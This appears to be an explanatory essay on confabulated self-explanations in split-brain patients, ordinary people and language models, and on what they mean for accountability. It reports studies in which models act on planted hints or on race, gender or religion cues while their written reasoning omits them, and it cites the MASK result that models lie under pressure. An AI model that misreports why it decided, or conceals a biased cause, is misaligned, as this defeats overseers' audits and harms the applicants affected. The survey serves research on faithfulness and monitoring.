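# Confabulated self-explanations in humans and AI, and what they imply for accountability

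## What confabulated explanations are and why accountability relies on explanations

Confabulation is giving a false or ungrounded account without intending to deceive and without knowing that it is ungrounded. Neurologists use the word for patients who fill gaps in their memory with invented events. Psychologists and philosophers have extended it to healthy people who wrongly explain their own choices. Language models, the AI systems that produce text and now also make decisions, also give plausible reasons that can be false. Anyone who has to check a decision therefore needs to know how reliable the decision-maker's own explanation is as evidence.

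Suppose a reviewer, either a person or an AI system, rejects a job applicant who has the right qualifications, a past gap in employment and an unusual surname. The surname tipped the decision, and the same application under a different name would have led to an interview. When a manager asks why the applicant was rejected, the reviewer cites the gap and is not hiding anything. In this example, the reviewer is the agent, meaning the person or system that made the decision, and the remark about the gap is the agent's self-explanation.

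Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. In one set-up, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates 10 to 11% higher. On the 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal changed the decision, the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. The direction of such bias varies between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen models and found that OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, its 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and its 2026 model showed no gap. However, *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found some name-linked bias in every model it tested, though it used contrived choices. Human résumé reviewers have also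 long shown this kind of bias.

### Confabulation and its neighbours

According to *Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017), people confabulate in everyday life when they don't know some key causes of a choice but make an ill-grounded claim about those causes. *Confabulation, Rationalisation and Morality* (Jefferson, 2018) likewise describes sincerely believed explanations that are ill-grounded and normally inaccurate. They are not always inaccurate, because someone without the relevant evidence can still be right by accident. A reviewer who cites employment gaps for every decision, whatever the actual cause, will sometimes be right, but the explanation will still be ill-grounded.

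Some definitions add conditions. The philosopher William Hirstein's, for example, requires that the confabulator would know the claim was ill-grounded if their brain worked properly. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* objects that "should have known" implies "could have known", but healthy people often have no introspective access to what caused their choices, as with the reviewer in the story.

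A reviewer who knows that an applicant's surname decided the matter but cites an employment gap is lying. Ordinary error is harder to distinguish from confabulation. Bortolotti illustrates the difference with imagined shoppers who all give the same reason for choosing a pair of stockings. Similarly, three reviewers asked why they rejected an applicant might all cite an employment gap in the same words. The first misread a date and rejected the applicant because of the supposed gap, so the belief is false but the explanation of the decision is accurate. The second reacted to the surname without realizing it, and is confabulating. The third took "why?" as a request for good reasons and offered the gap as one, without meaning that it influenced the decision.

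Self-deception is even closer to confabulation. Bortolotti describes a hiring director who learns about implicit bias at a training workshop but refuses to accept that it affects her own choices, because she sees herself as an egalitarian. The information is available to her, but a motive keeps her from using it. Bortolotti still counts her as confabulating, so the boundary is blurred. But much confabulation needs no such motive, because the person never had the information.

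AI researchers also use "confabulation" in a different sense, for a model's false statements about the world, such as an invented court case. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) applies the term to wrong answers that persist however the model is run, for instance because the facts postdate its training. When a model misstates why it rejected an applicant, the false statement is about its own decision, and every fact it cites about the applicant may be correct.

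### What "sincere" can mean for a model

People are sincere when they believe what they say, but whether a model believes anything is disputed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" when researchers cannot tell what a model assesses as true.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) use a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it consistently gives when nothing pushes it to mislead. For each of 1,500 factual propositions, they first put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement. They then asked it about the proposition three times in neutral wording, with two further indirect questions where the answer was yes or no. They counted a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicted the neutral answers. Ten prominent models of early 2025 lied on between 27% and 63%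 of the examples, so we can't assume that a model is sincere.

The idea gives a modest standard for self-explanations. A model is sincere in citing the gap if there is no sign that it represents a different answer from the one it gives. This means it cites the gap under neutral and indirect questioning as well as under pressure, and nothing in its other outputs or internal computations indicates that it is holding back the surname as its answer. How much weight the lack of such signs deserves depends on how thoroughly someone has looked for them.

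This standard leaves open whether models have beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts its behaviour. The paper also warns that models readily slip into role-play and that their apparent beliefs shift easily with context. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested the pragmatic view in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each case, such as whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, and inferred a single numerical degree of belief from some of the answers. For highly capable models, this number correctly ranked the remaining answers in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons. Smolin and Wilder conclude that belief is a useful abstraction for such models, and set aside whether it is more than that.

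### Plausible, faithful and justified explanations

A sincere explanation can be wrong in a way that listeners can't detect from the explanation alone. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the decision. The employment gap is a plausible reason for the rejection because employers often care about gaps, but that general fact doesn't show whether the gap led to this rejection.

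Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also reject human ratings as a measure of faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights, even though they misrepresent what the model relied on.

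Researchers have to use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. An obvious test is to remove the gap from the application and see whether the rejection stands. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, point out that a language model can change its answer between identical runs, or because a comma is missing, so a single comparison shows little.

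Faithfulness is also separate from justification. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of a decision, while a justification gives a reason that counts in its favour. The computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts, warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the answer. If the post requires unbroken recent practice, the gap justifies the rejection even if the surname caused it. In that case, "I rejected her because of her surname" would be faithful but would not justify the rejection. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that attaches a coherent rationale to a choice deserves credit for producing a rationale, but that further evidence is needed to identify the source of the choice.

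### Access and inference

An agent can arrive at a self-explanation in two ways. It can use privileged access, which is information about its own processes that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. Or it can infer a likely cause from the decision, the circumstances and what usually influences decisions of that kind, as a stranger with the same facts could. Bortolotti reports the philosopher Peter Carruthers's view that people always know their own minds by interpretation, the way they know other people's. She makes a narrower claim herself, that people who confabulate know what they chose but lack information about how the choice came about.

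An inferred report is often true, because most decisions have ordinary causes. If an applicant for a driving job has no licence, the reviewer will correctly cite that as the reason for rejection, and a stranger reading the file would guess the same. Inference fails when the real cause seems like an absurd reason. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Tim Wilson remarked in 1977 that it seems "outrageous" for a judgement of a nightgown's quality to depend on where it lies in a row, and a surname is about as poor a reason for judging an accountant. Accuracy alone is therefore no evidence that an agent has access to the causes of its decisions. To show access, the agent would have to explain its decisions more accurately than an observer who had all the same outward facts.

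How well inference works also depends on what can be observed. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model tune software and explain why each change should help. When it tuned compiler settings, where the available measurements reveal little about the hardware, 72% of its changes succeeded, but only 41% of its explanations matched what the measurements then showed. When it tuned neural network training, where the relevant quantities are directly observable, 60% of its changes succeeded and 90% of its explanations matched. The explanations had the same coherent form in both tasks. The study covered only these two tasks, and it does not measure self-knowledge because the model was explaining software, not itself.

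### How a language model produces an explanation

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The model produces every word this way, including "reject". Developers train the network on very large amounts of writing, then train it further to give useful answers. While processing text, the network also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which don't appear in the text it produces.

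The chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer or action. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a step written there can change what follows. The chain of thought is therefore part of how the model reaches its decision, but not all of it. The surname can also affect the decision through the model's activations, including by influencing which arguments the model writes down.

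*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) defines an unverbalized bias as a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but that the model rarely cites as a justification. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications with identical finances that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one chain of thought, but said in the other that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Similar behavior can occur without a sensitive attribute. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models answer yes both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, to "Is Y bigger than X?", with a plausible argument each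 time.

A later account is an explanation that someone requests after a decision, so it cannot have influenced that decision. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) describes producing such an account as just another run of the model: the network receives the earlier exchange plus the question "why?" and generates text that fits. Sarkar concludes that this text cannot reflect the process behind the first answer, because the model has no information about that process. This conclusion is too strong to take as settled. Within one conversation, the network's computations on the earlier text feed into its later ones, so some information about what influenced the decision could reach the account. Only experiments can show whether it does. This possibility is ruled out if a newer version of the model produces the account or if the original text is missing.

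### What accountability uses explanations for

Holding an agent accountable for a decision involves finding what caused it, assigning responsibility for it and preventing a repeat. Explanations help with all three. Herrewijnen and colleagues say models' self-explanations can be useful for auditing, debugging and contesting automated decisions, but add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

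If the rejected applicant complains, an investigator might read that the reviewer objected to an employment gap, find the gap in the résumé and close the case. The gap exists, but it was not the reason for the rejection. A liar might have contradicted himself or left a revealing message, but a sincere reviewer isn't hiding anything. In a blog post, *Confabulation*, Bortolotti describes a recruiter who prefers Tim to Arya out of unnoticed bias and explains the choice by saying Tim has more experience. She writes that the explanation makes the bias harder to detect, though stating it at least lets colleagues challenge the evidence. Her recruiter's colleagues could show that the claim is false, because Arya has just as much experience. When the stated fact is true, as with the employment gap, someone would have to compare how the reviewer treated other applicants with gaps.

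People then assign responsibility wrongly. The rejection appears to result from the applicant's own record, and the reviewer appears to have applied a strict but neutral standard. If the reviewer is an AI, the false explanation can also shift blame from one organisation to another. A severe view of employment gaps may come from the employer's instructions, whereas a reaction to surnames may come from how the developer trained the model. An investigator who accepts the gap as the reason for the rejection has no reason to question the developer.

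Confabulated explanations undermine prevention most directly, because they lead people to fix the wrong problem. The firm tells its reviewers to disregard gaps, and they reject the next applicant with that surname for "limited experience". Admitting bias does not remove it either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models guess which of several texts a teenager had written, then revealed the answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. The model that described the bias most fluently also showed the strongest bias in its judgements.

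## Split-brain patients and other neurological cases

To show that a self-explanation is confabulated, a researcher needs to know what caused the action and that the speaker had no information about that cause. Both are hard to establish in everyday life but easier in people whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected.

The corpus callosum is the large bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop seizures spreading between them, though the operation is now a rare last resort for severe epilepsy, according to the University of California, Santa Barbara. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts how the research began. Patients seemed so normal after the operation that the brain researcher Roger Sperry wondered what the corpus callosum did. He found that when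 he cut both it and the crossing of the optic nerves in animals, they had to relearn with one eye a task they had learned with the other. His student Michael Gazzaniga began testing human patients in the early 1960s.

Gazzaniga's method relies on the fact that each hemisphere receives the opposite half of the visual field and mainly controls the opposite hand, while in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. The patient looks at a dot in the centre of a screen while a picture flashes to the left of it, too briefly for the eyes to move there. Only the right hemisphere receives the picture. The patient can't name it, but can pick out a matching object with the left hand.

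### The shovel and the command to stand

Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux reported the best-known case in 1978. They showed a chicken claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. He pointed to a chicken with his right hand, to match the claw, and to a shovel with his left, to match the snow. They then asked him why he had chosen those pictures.

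*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* points out that one would expect the patient to explain the chicken but not the shovel, because his speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow. In Gazzaniga's account on a website of The Planetary Society, the patient matched the chicken to the claw he had seen, then added that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". The first half of this answer is a faithful explanation and the second half is false, but someone who hadn't seen the snow scene would have had no reason to doubt either.

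In the second case, a patient known as P.S. had a right hemisphere that could read but not produce speech, so the experimenters could flash written commands to it. When the command was "stand up", P.S. stood. An experimenter asked why, and he said he needed to stretch. LeDoux and colleagues call this "pure confabulation", since the left hemisphere had no access to the command. The cause of the action is also more certain here than in the shovel case, where the experimenters inferred from the match between shovel and snow that the snow scene had guided the left hand.

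In *A Divided Mind*, LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) reported that P.S. had more language in his right hemisphere than any other split-brain patient studied until then. When researchers questioned that hemisphere, he could answer by arranging Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. Asked this way which job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", though he regularly said aloud that he would be a draftsman. His first seizures, at about age two, came from the left side of the brain, which may be why language developed on both sides. LeDoux and his colleagues warned that his case shows what can exist and should not be taken as the norm.

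### The interpreter hypothesis

Gazzaniga explains such answers by proposing that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constantly explains what a person perceives and does, including actions that started elsewhere in the brain. Roser and Gazzaniga (2004), in *Automatic Brains—Interpretive Minds*, extend the idea to everyone. They argue that most of the brain's work happens outside awareness, and that the interpreter combines the results into a personal narrative. On their view, we notice the interpreter only when surgery or injury deprives it of information and it makes obvious errors.

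Roser and Gazzaniga also cite an experiment that required no speech. Split-brain patients predicted, over many trials, whether a light would appear at the top or the bottom of a screen. If it appears at the top 80% of the time, always predicting "top" is right 80% of the time, but predicting "top" on a random 80% of trials is right only 68% of the time. Patients used the better strategy when responding with the right hemisphere and the worse one with the left. Healthy people also use the worse one. Roser and Gazzaniga take this as a sign that the left hemisphere looks for patterns even when doing so hurts performance. But nobody in the experiment had to explain their behaviour, so it supports the claim about self-explanations only indirectly.

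LeDoux and his co-authors recall another account, based on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. The patient notices that his body has done something he didn't initiate, finds the mismatch unpleasant, and relieves the discomfort by producing a reason. The interpreter, by contrast, would produce explanations routinely, without needing discomfort to prompt them. The cases of the shovel and the command to stand fit both accounts.

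Neither case shows that the interpreter works the same way in an intact brain. Cutting the corpus callosum guarantees that information is missing. Psychologists such as Nisbett and Wilson used other methods to study whether healthy people also lack information about the causes of their choices.

### Denied paralysis and false memories

Some people whose left side is paralysed after a stroke insist that they can move it. When asked to raise the arm, they may say that they are tired or don't feel like it. Roser and Gazzaniga suggest that these denials come from interpreting incomplete information, because the damage can remove awareness of a function along with the function. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients Can Be due to a Disconnection From the Left Interpreter* makes the link to split-brain patients explicit in its title. The cases differ because a stroke destroys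 brain tissue, possibly including tissue that would have registered the paralysis, while both hemispheres of a split-brain patient keep working.

Korsakoff's syndrome is a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, usually after years of heavy drinking. A patient who has spent a month in hospital may describe going to the office yesterday. Patients can't form lasting new memories and often fail to notice that an old one belongs to another time. Unlike split-brain patients, they have connected hemispheres, and their false statements are mostly about events rather than reasons for acting.

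These patients can all sound equally sure of themselves, although different things have gone wrong in their brains. So even among humans, similar confabulations are not evidence of a shared mechanism.

### What a few patients can show

Most split-brain research comes from about a dozen patients, according to Discover's *The last of the split brain patients*. But the shovel case alone shows that a person can give a fluent, confident reason without the relevant information and with no sign of deceit. Fluency and confidence therefore don't prove that a speaker knows why they acted.

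The cases can't show how often people confabulate, even among split-brain patients. LeDoux and his co-authors write that the left hemisphere "routinely" came up with a story, and Roser and Gazzaniga write that patients "often" did, but neither paper reports how many times patients said they didn't know. The patients had also lived with severe epilepsy, so any rate measured in them might not apply to people with healthy brains.

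In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025), Bekir, Hopf and colleagues tested three patients with a completely cut corpus callosum and one with a partial cut. When they put an object in the left hand of one patient, TJ, she said she felt nothing rather than inventing a name for it. Yet she could accurately locate touches on that hand by pointing with its thumb.

TJ responded differently when she had to copy patterns with coloured blocks. Using her right hand, she couldn't even arrange four blocks into a square, and she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then copied five of six patterns correctly with her left hand. Bekir and colleagues suggest that her explanation came from the interpreter, but call the observation anecdotal because she made only two attempts with her right hand. Her complaint may also have been partly true. In another test she could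 not say how many fingers an experimenter was holding up on her left, so her speaking hemisphere did lack half the visual field.

When asked what she was holding, TJ admitted she felt nothing, but when she could see herself failing, she offered a cause. Patients may confabulate mainly when there is a visible action or failure to explain, though one patient is not enough to establish this.

### How divided the patients are

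The shovel answer counts as confabulation only if the snow scene never reached the speaking hemisphere. In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged the textbook view of complete separation. Their two patients could not compare pictures across the two halves of the visual field. But they could report a stimulus anywhere in the field, and they recognised its location, orientation and identity well above chance. This held whether they answered with the left hand, with the right hand or in speech. Pinto and colleagues conclude that the surgery divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

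*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018), a reply co-written by Gazzaniga, offers other explanations. One is cross-cueing, in which one hemisphere picks up information from the other's behaviour, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face. An earlier patient, L.B., could name digits from 2 to 9 flashed to his right hemisphere, but he took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one number "stood out". A correct spoken answer therefore doesn't prove that the digit reached the speaking hemisphere directly.

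Volz and colleagues add that either hemisphere can sometimes control both hands. When the patient J.W. received the word "hot" in one hemisphere and "dog" in the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it. He never drew a hot dog, so the drawing depicted both words but showed no sign that he had combined their meanings.

Researchers from both sides then wrote a joint review, *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two, and that patients can say whether something appeared, and where, across the whole visual field. Patients in the early studies who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they couldn't identify what they saw.

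Results from the 2025 patients support the older picture. TJ located all 26 touches when she responded with the hand that had been touched, but only 4 of 30, no better than chance, when she had to show the matching spot on the other hand. The other two patients with complete cuts showed the same pattern, though one of them did only seven trials. The patient with the partial cut, who had kept about a centimetre of the corpus callosum, showed no disconnection when tested about six years after surgery. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reports brain scans that likewise showed widespread communication between the hemispheres in patients with partial cuts.

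A small uncut remnant could therefore undermine an older case such as that of P.S., who had his operation in 1976, before doctors could check the cut with magnetic resonance imaging. However, LeDoux and colleagues had a behavioural check. In the spelling test, P.S. could never say aloud the words they had flashed to his right hemisphere.

Most of the shovel case holds however the dispute about consciousness is resolved, because it depends only on the patient's being unable to put the content of the snow scene into words, not on how many minds he has. If anything, the joint review makes his explanation more puzzling. A patient who knew that something had appeared on the left, but not what it was, had good reason to say he didn't know why he chose the shovel.

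### A reasonable guess under pressure

A more charitable reading doesn't require a special system in the left hemisphere. The question "Why did you do that?" presupposes a reason, and an experimenter is waiting for one. The patient sees his hand on a shovel and knows only about a chicken claw. His explanation, that the shovel is for cleaning out the shed, is a sensible hypothesis, and a bystander with the same information might have offered it too.

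The patient's tone counts somewhat against this reading. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes him as beginning "Oh, that's simple", which doesn't sound like a guess. But people often state guesses firmly, and this is one remark by one patient. Pinto and his co-authors collected confidence ratings for what patients saw, but not for the reasons they gave.

Researchers could test this better by telling patients that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and asking how sure they are of each reason separately. If a patient were less sure about the shovel than about the chicken, that would suggest he knew he was guessing, while equal confidence would suggest he couldn't tell an inference from something he knew. The result would determine whether "confabulation" is the right word, but it would not make his answer more useful to someone trying to find out why he chose the shovel.

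### The comparison with language models

Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, compares split-brain patients with language models that write a chain of thought. In some experiments, a hint in the prompt determines the model's answer, but the written reasoning is a tidy derivation that never mentions the hint. Šekrst calls this structurally analogous to a patient who acts on information from the right hemisphere and explains the action with the left.

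The likeness between split-brain patients and AI models is partly structural. If the system that produces an explanation has no information about what caused an action, it can only supply a likely cause, which may sound no different from real knowledge. This applied to P.S. when he explained why he stood up, and it applies to a model that has to explain a decision by an earlier version of itself without the original text.

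The hint experiments fit less well. The patient's speaking hemisphere never received the snow scene, but the hint is still in the text that the model processes as it writes its reasoning. The model may instead lack information about the hint's influence on its answer. A language model also has no separate speaking part cut off from the rest, since the same network produces both the decision and the explanation.

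As with people, an accurate explanation doesn't prove that a model has access to its own processing. Šekrst gives the example of a model completing a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found that the network represents Texas internally before it outputs "Austin". An explanation that mentioned Texas would match this computation, but the model could have produced that explanation from knowledge of geography alone.

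The rest of the comparison is only an analogy. It doesn't show that a model has an interpreter like Gazzaniga's, feels discomfort at an unexplained action or has a sense of self to protect. Šekrst doesn't claim that models are conscious, and attributes their false explanations partly to developers training them to give reasons that people find acceptable. That cause has no counterpart in the surgery. Models are also much easier to study. Researchers can run a model thousands of times, with and without a hint, and count how often its explanation leaves out the cause, which nobody could do with P.S.

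## Experiments that plant a cause and ask for reasons

In split-brain studies, researchers knew from the surgery that the speaking hemisphere had missed the cause of an action. To study people with intact brains, or language models, experimenters have to plant a cause themselves. They randomly vary one factor, such as the name on a résumé, keep everything else the same, and check that the change affects decisions. Then they ask the person or model for reasons, or read the reasons already written, and check whether the planted cause is among them.

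Suppose 100 reviewers see an application under an unusual surname and 60 reject it, while another 100 see it under a common surname and 45 reject it. If that difference is too large to be chance, the surname changed about 15 decisions. Nobody can tell which 15, so a reviewer who says he rejected the application because of an employment gap may well be right. A model can assess both versions, so researchers can identify individual decisions that changed with the surname.

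### Four identical pairs of stockings

In the best-known human example, from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), researchers posing as consumer surveyors laid four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. They explained their choices by qualities such as the knit, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers asked directly whether position could have affected them, virtually everyone said no.

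The shoppers could see where each pair lay and knew which one they had picked, but missed the link between position and choice. The split-brain patient P.S., who stood up on command, was missing more, because his speaking hemisphere had no information about the command itself.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have "little or no direct introspective access" to their higher-order cognitive processes. They argued that people instead judge which causes seem plausible, so they name the wrong cause when the real one seems implausible, such as an item's position in a row.

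If people explain their own judgments using shared ideas about causes, strangers should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in 1977 with a fictional job applicant called Jill. They varied five facts about her, including whether she was attractive, had good grades or had spilled coffee at her interview. Students rated Jill and said how much each fact had influenced them. Other people, who never saw her file, guessed how much such facts would influence a rating. Their guesses closely matched the students' reports, but neither the guesses nor the reports matched the actual effects, except for ratings of Jill's intelligence, where both groups correctly said that grades mattered.

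So an investigator could have learned nearly as much by asking strangers as by asking the students. The matching answers don't prove that the students were also guessing, since two people can reach the same answer in different ways.

### Was the test fair?

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that the experiment required people to report something they couldn't observe. An effect of position shows up only when someone compares many choices. The experimenter had everyone's results, but each shopper had made only one choice. Smith and Miller also complained that the theory was hard to refute, because its defenders could dismiss any accurate report as a good guess. They suggested that people have better access to their thinking on new and absorbing tasks than on habitual ones.

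The objection about comparison doesn't justify the shoppers' answers, because someone who couldn't know the cause could have said so. But it does mean that the shoppers were ignorant of a statistical effect, which is less alarming than being ignorant of their own thinking. The same objection applies to language models. On any one run, a model is given a question either with a hint or without it, and has no record of what it would have answered in the other case.

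K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, blamed the timing and wording of the questions. They argued that people can report what they are attending to while they work, for example by thinking aloud, but infer an answer when someone later asks a general "why?". A model's chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, and its later account resembles an answer to that "why?", so the chain of thought would be better evidence. The comparison is loose, though, because developers train models to write text that leads to good answers rather than to report how they reached them.

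Ben Newell and David Shanks made a more damaging criticism in a 2014 review of research on unconscious influences. They argued that position may not have caused the shoppers' choices. Shoppers probably examined the stockings from left to right, and those who found no difference may have settled on the last pair. If so, the order of inspection influenced the choice, and shoppers who denied being swayed by position were telling the truth. Newell and Shanks want tests of awareness to ask about the right cause, promptly, and in a way that can detect partial knowledge. Here that would mean asking shoppers how they had compared the pairs. The criticism explains the denials better than it explains why shoppers cited the knit, which was the same in every pair.

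### What people can report

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues studied ordinary choices between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent. Across five studies, people made choices and then described how they had made them. The researchers used computational models to infer each person's method from the choices alone. For instance, someone who keeps taking the cheaper flat despite a longer commute is giving rent more weight than commute time.

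The self-reports were often accurate, and more accurate than the judgements of informed third-party observers. That comparison is needed to distinguish access to one's own mind from good guessing. The result is evidence against the broad claim that people know their own minds only the way an outside observer would.

The results conflict less than they seem to. People expect to weigh rent, which is printed in the listing, but they don't expect to weigh an item's position in a row or a juror's race in a mock jury selection. A reviewer may therefore report accurately how she balances experience against qualifications, but not how a surname affects her judgment. Morris and colleagues also did not plant a cause. They judged accuracy against a model fitted to the attributes they measured, which could miss an influence that nobody thought to record.

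### Planted hints in language models

Miles Turpin and colleagues applied this design to chains of thought in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one experiment, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter on a new question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought argued for the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern. Position influenced the choice here too, as it seemed to with the stockings, but the models were following a pattern in text rather than inspecting a row of goods.

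Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known version in 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Some of the planted hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

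Anthropic reports that the chains of thought that left out the hint were substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Training the model on hard mathematics and coding problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models chose them more than 99% of the time, but in most of these set-ups they mentioned using the hints in under 2% of cases. One model, asked what increases the risk of cancer, wrote a long argument for the hinted answer, fish, when the right answer was obesity.

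### The faithfulness score

Researchers usually turn these results into a score. They take every question on which a model gives some other answer without the hint and the hinted answer with it. The score is the share of those switches in which the reasoning credits the hint:

$$F = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer that credit the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

Models sometimes switch their answers by accident. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that randomness and small changes in wording made models switch about 1 to 5% of the time, compared with 10 to 30% for the cues they studied. Accidental switches lower the score unfairly, because the hint had no influence for the model to report.

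Chen and colleagues correct for this by looking at switches to answers that the hint did not recommend. Take only the questions whose original answer differs from the hint. Let *p* be the share on which the model switches to the hinted answer, *q* the share on which it switches to any other answer, and *n* the number of options. If accidental switches fall evenly across the options, a share *q*/(*n* − 2) will land on the hinted answer by accident. The corrected score is

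$$F_{\text{corrected}} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{F}{1-\dfrac{q}{(n-2)\,p}}\right)$$

Suppose a model answers 1,000 such questions with four options each. With the hint, it switches to the hinted answer on 200 questions and to one of the two remaining options on 40. It credits the hint in 60 of the 200, so the uncorrected score is 30%. The other 40 switches average 20 per option, so about 20 of the 200 switches to the hinted answer probably happened by chance too. That leaves about 180 switches caused by the hint, and the corrected score is 60/180, or about 33%.

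A weak hint makes the correction much larger. If only 30 questions switched to the hinted answer and nine mentioned the hint, the uncorrected score would again be 30%. But 20 of the 30 switches would probably have happened by chance, so the corrected score would rise to 90%, a figure that depends almost entirely on the estimate of chance switches.

The correction also assumes that a model that changes its answer by chance is equally likely to switch to any of the other options. This assumption fails when the hint is correct, because a model that got a question wrong may get it right on a second try. *CRoS* (2026) avoids the problem by planting only wrong hints, on questions that the model otherwise gets right. It also uses open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

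A model can get a perfect faithfulness score without getting better at explaining itself. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a wrapper, a program around the model, that deletes a hint the explanation doesn't credit and has the model answer again. If the model always gives the same output to the same input, it returns to the answer it gave without the hint. In every remaining case where the hint changes the answer, the explanation credits it, so the score is 100% by construction. For the rejected applicant, this could be better than an explanation that credits the surname, since the decision no longer depends on it. But someone has to suspect that the surname affected the decision before the program can delete it.

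### Results on newer models

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the hint test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. It used 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint, for 41,832 runs in all. When models switched answers, they credited the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Model size hardly predicted this rate. Two models with 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

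Part of the gap between these scores and the much lower 2025 ones comes from measurement. Young gave DeepSeek R1 a score of 74.8%, against 39% from Chen and colleagues and 59% from Chua and Evans. He points out that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge, another language model, used a broader definition of crediting a hint. He also did not correct for chance. One of his hints, which moved the target answer to the first position, produced only 186 switches in 5,976 runs (3%), no more than Chua and Evans would expect from accidents. Young left that hint out of his comparison of hints.

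The choice of judge greatly affects the measured rate. Young scored the same switches a second time with a program that searched for telltale words and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the hint about a professor's opinion rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. A chain of thought can easily contain the word "professor" without giving the professor's opinion as a reason, just as a reviewer can copy out an applicant's surname without admitting that it mattered.

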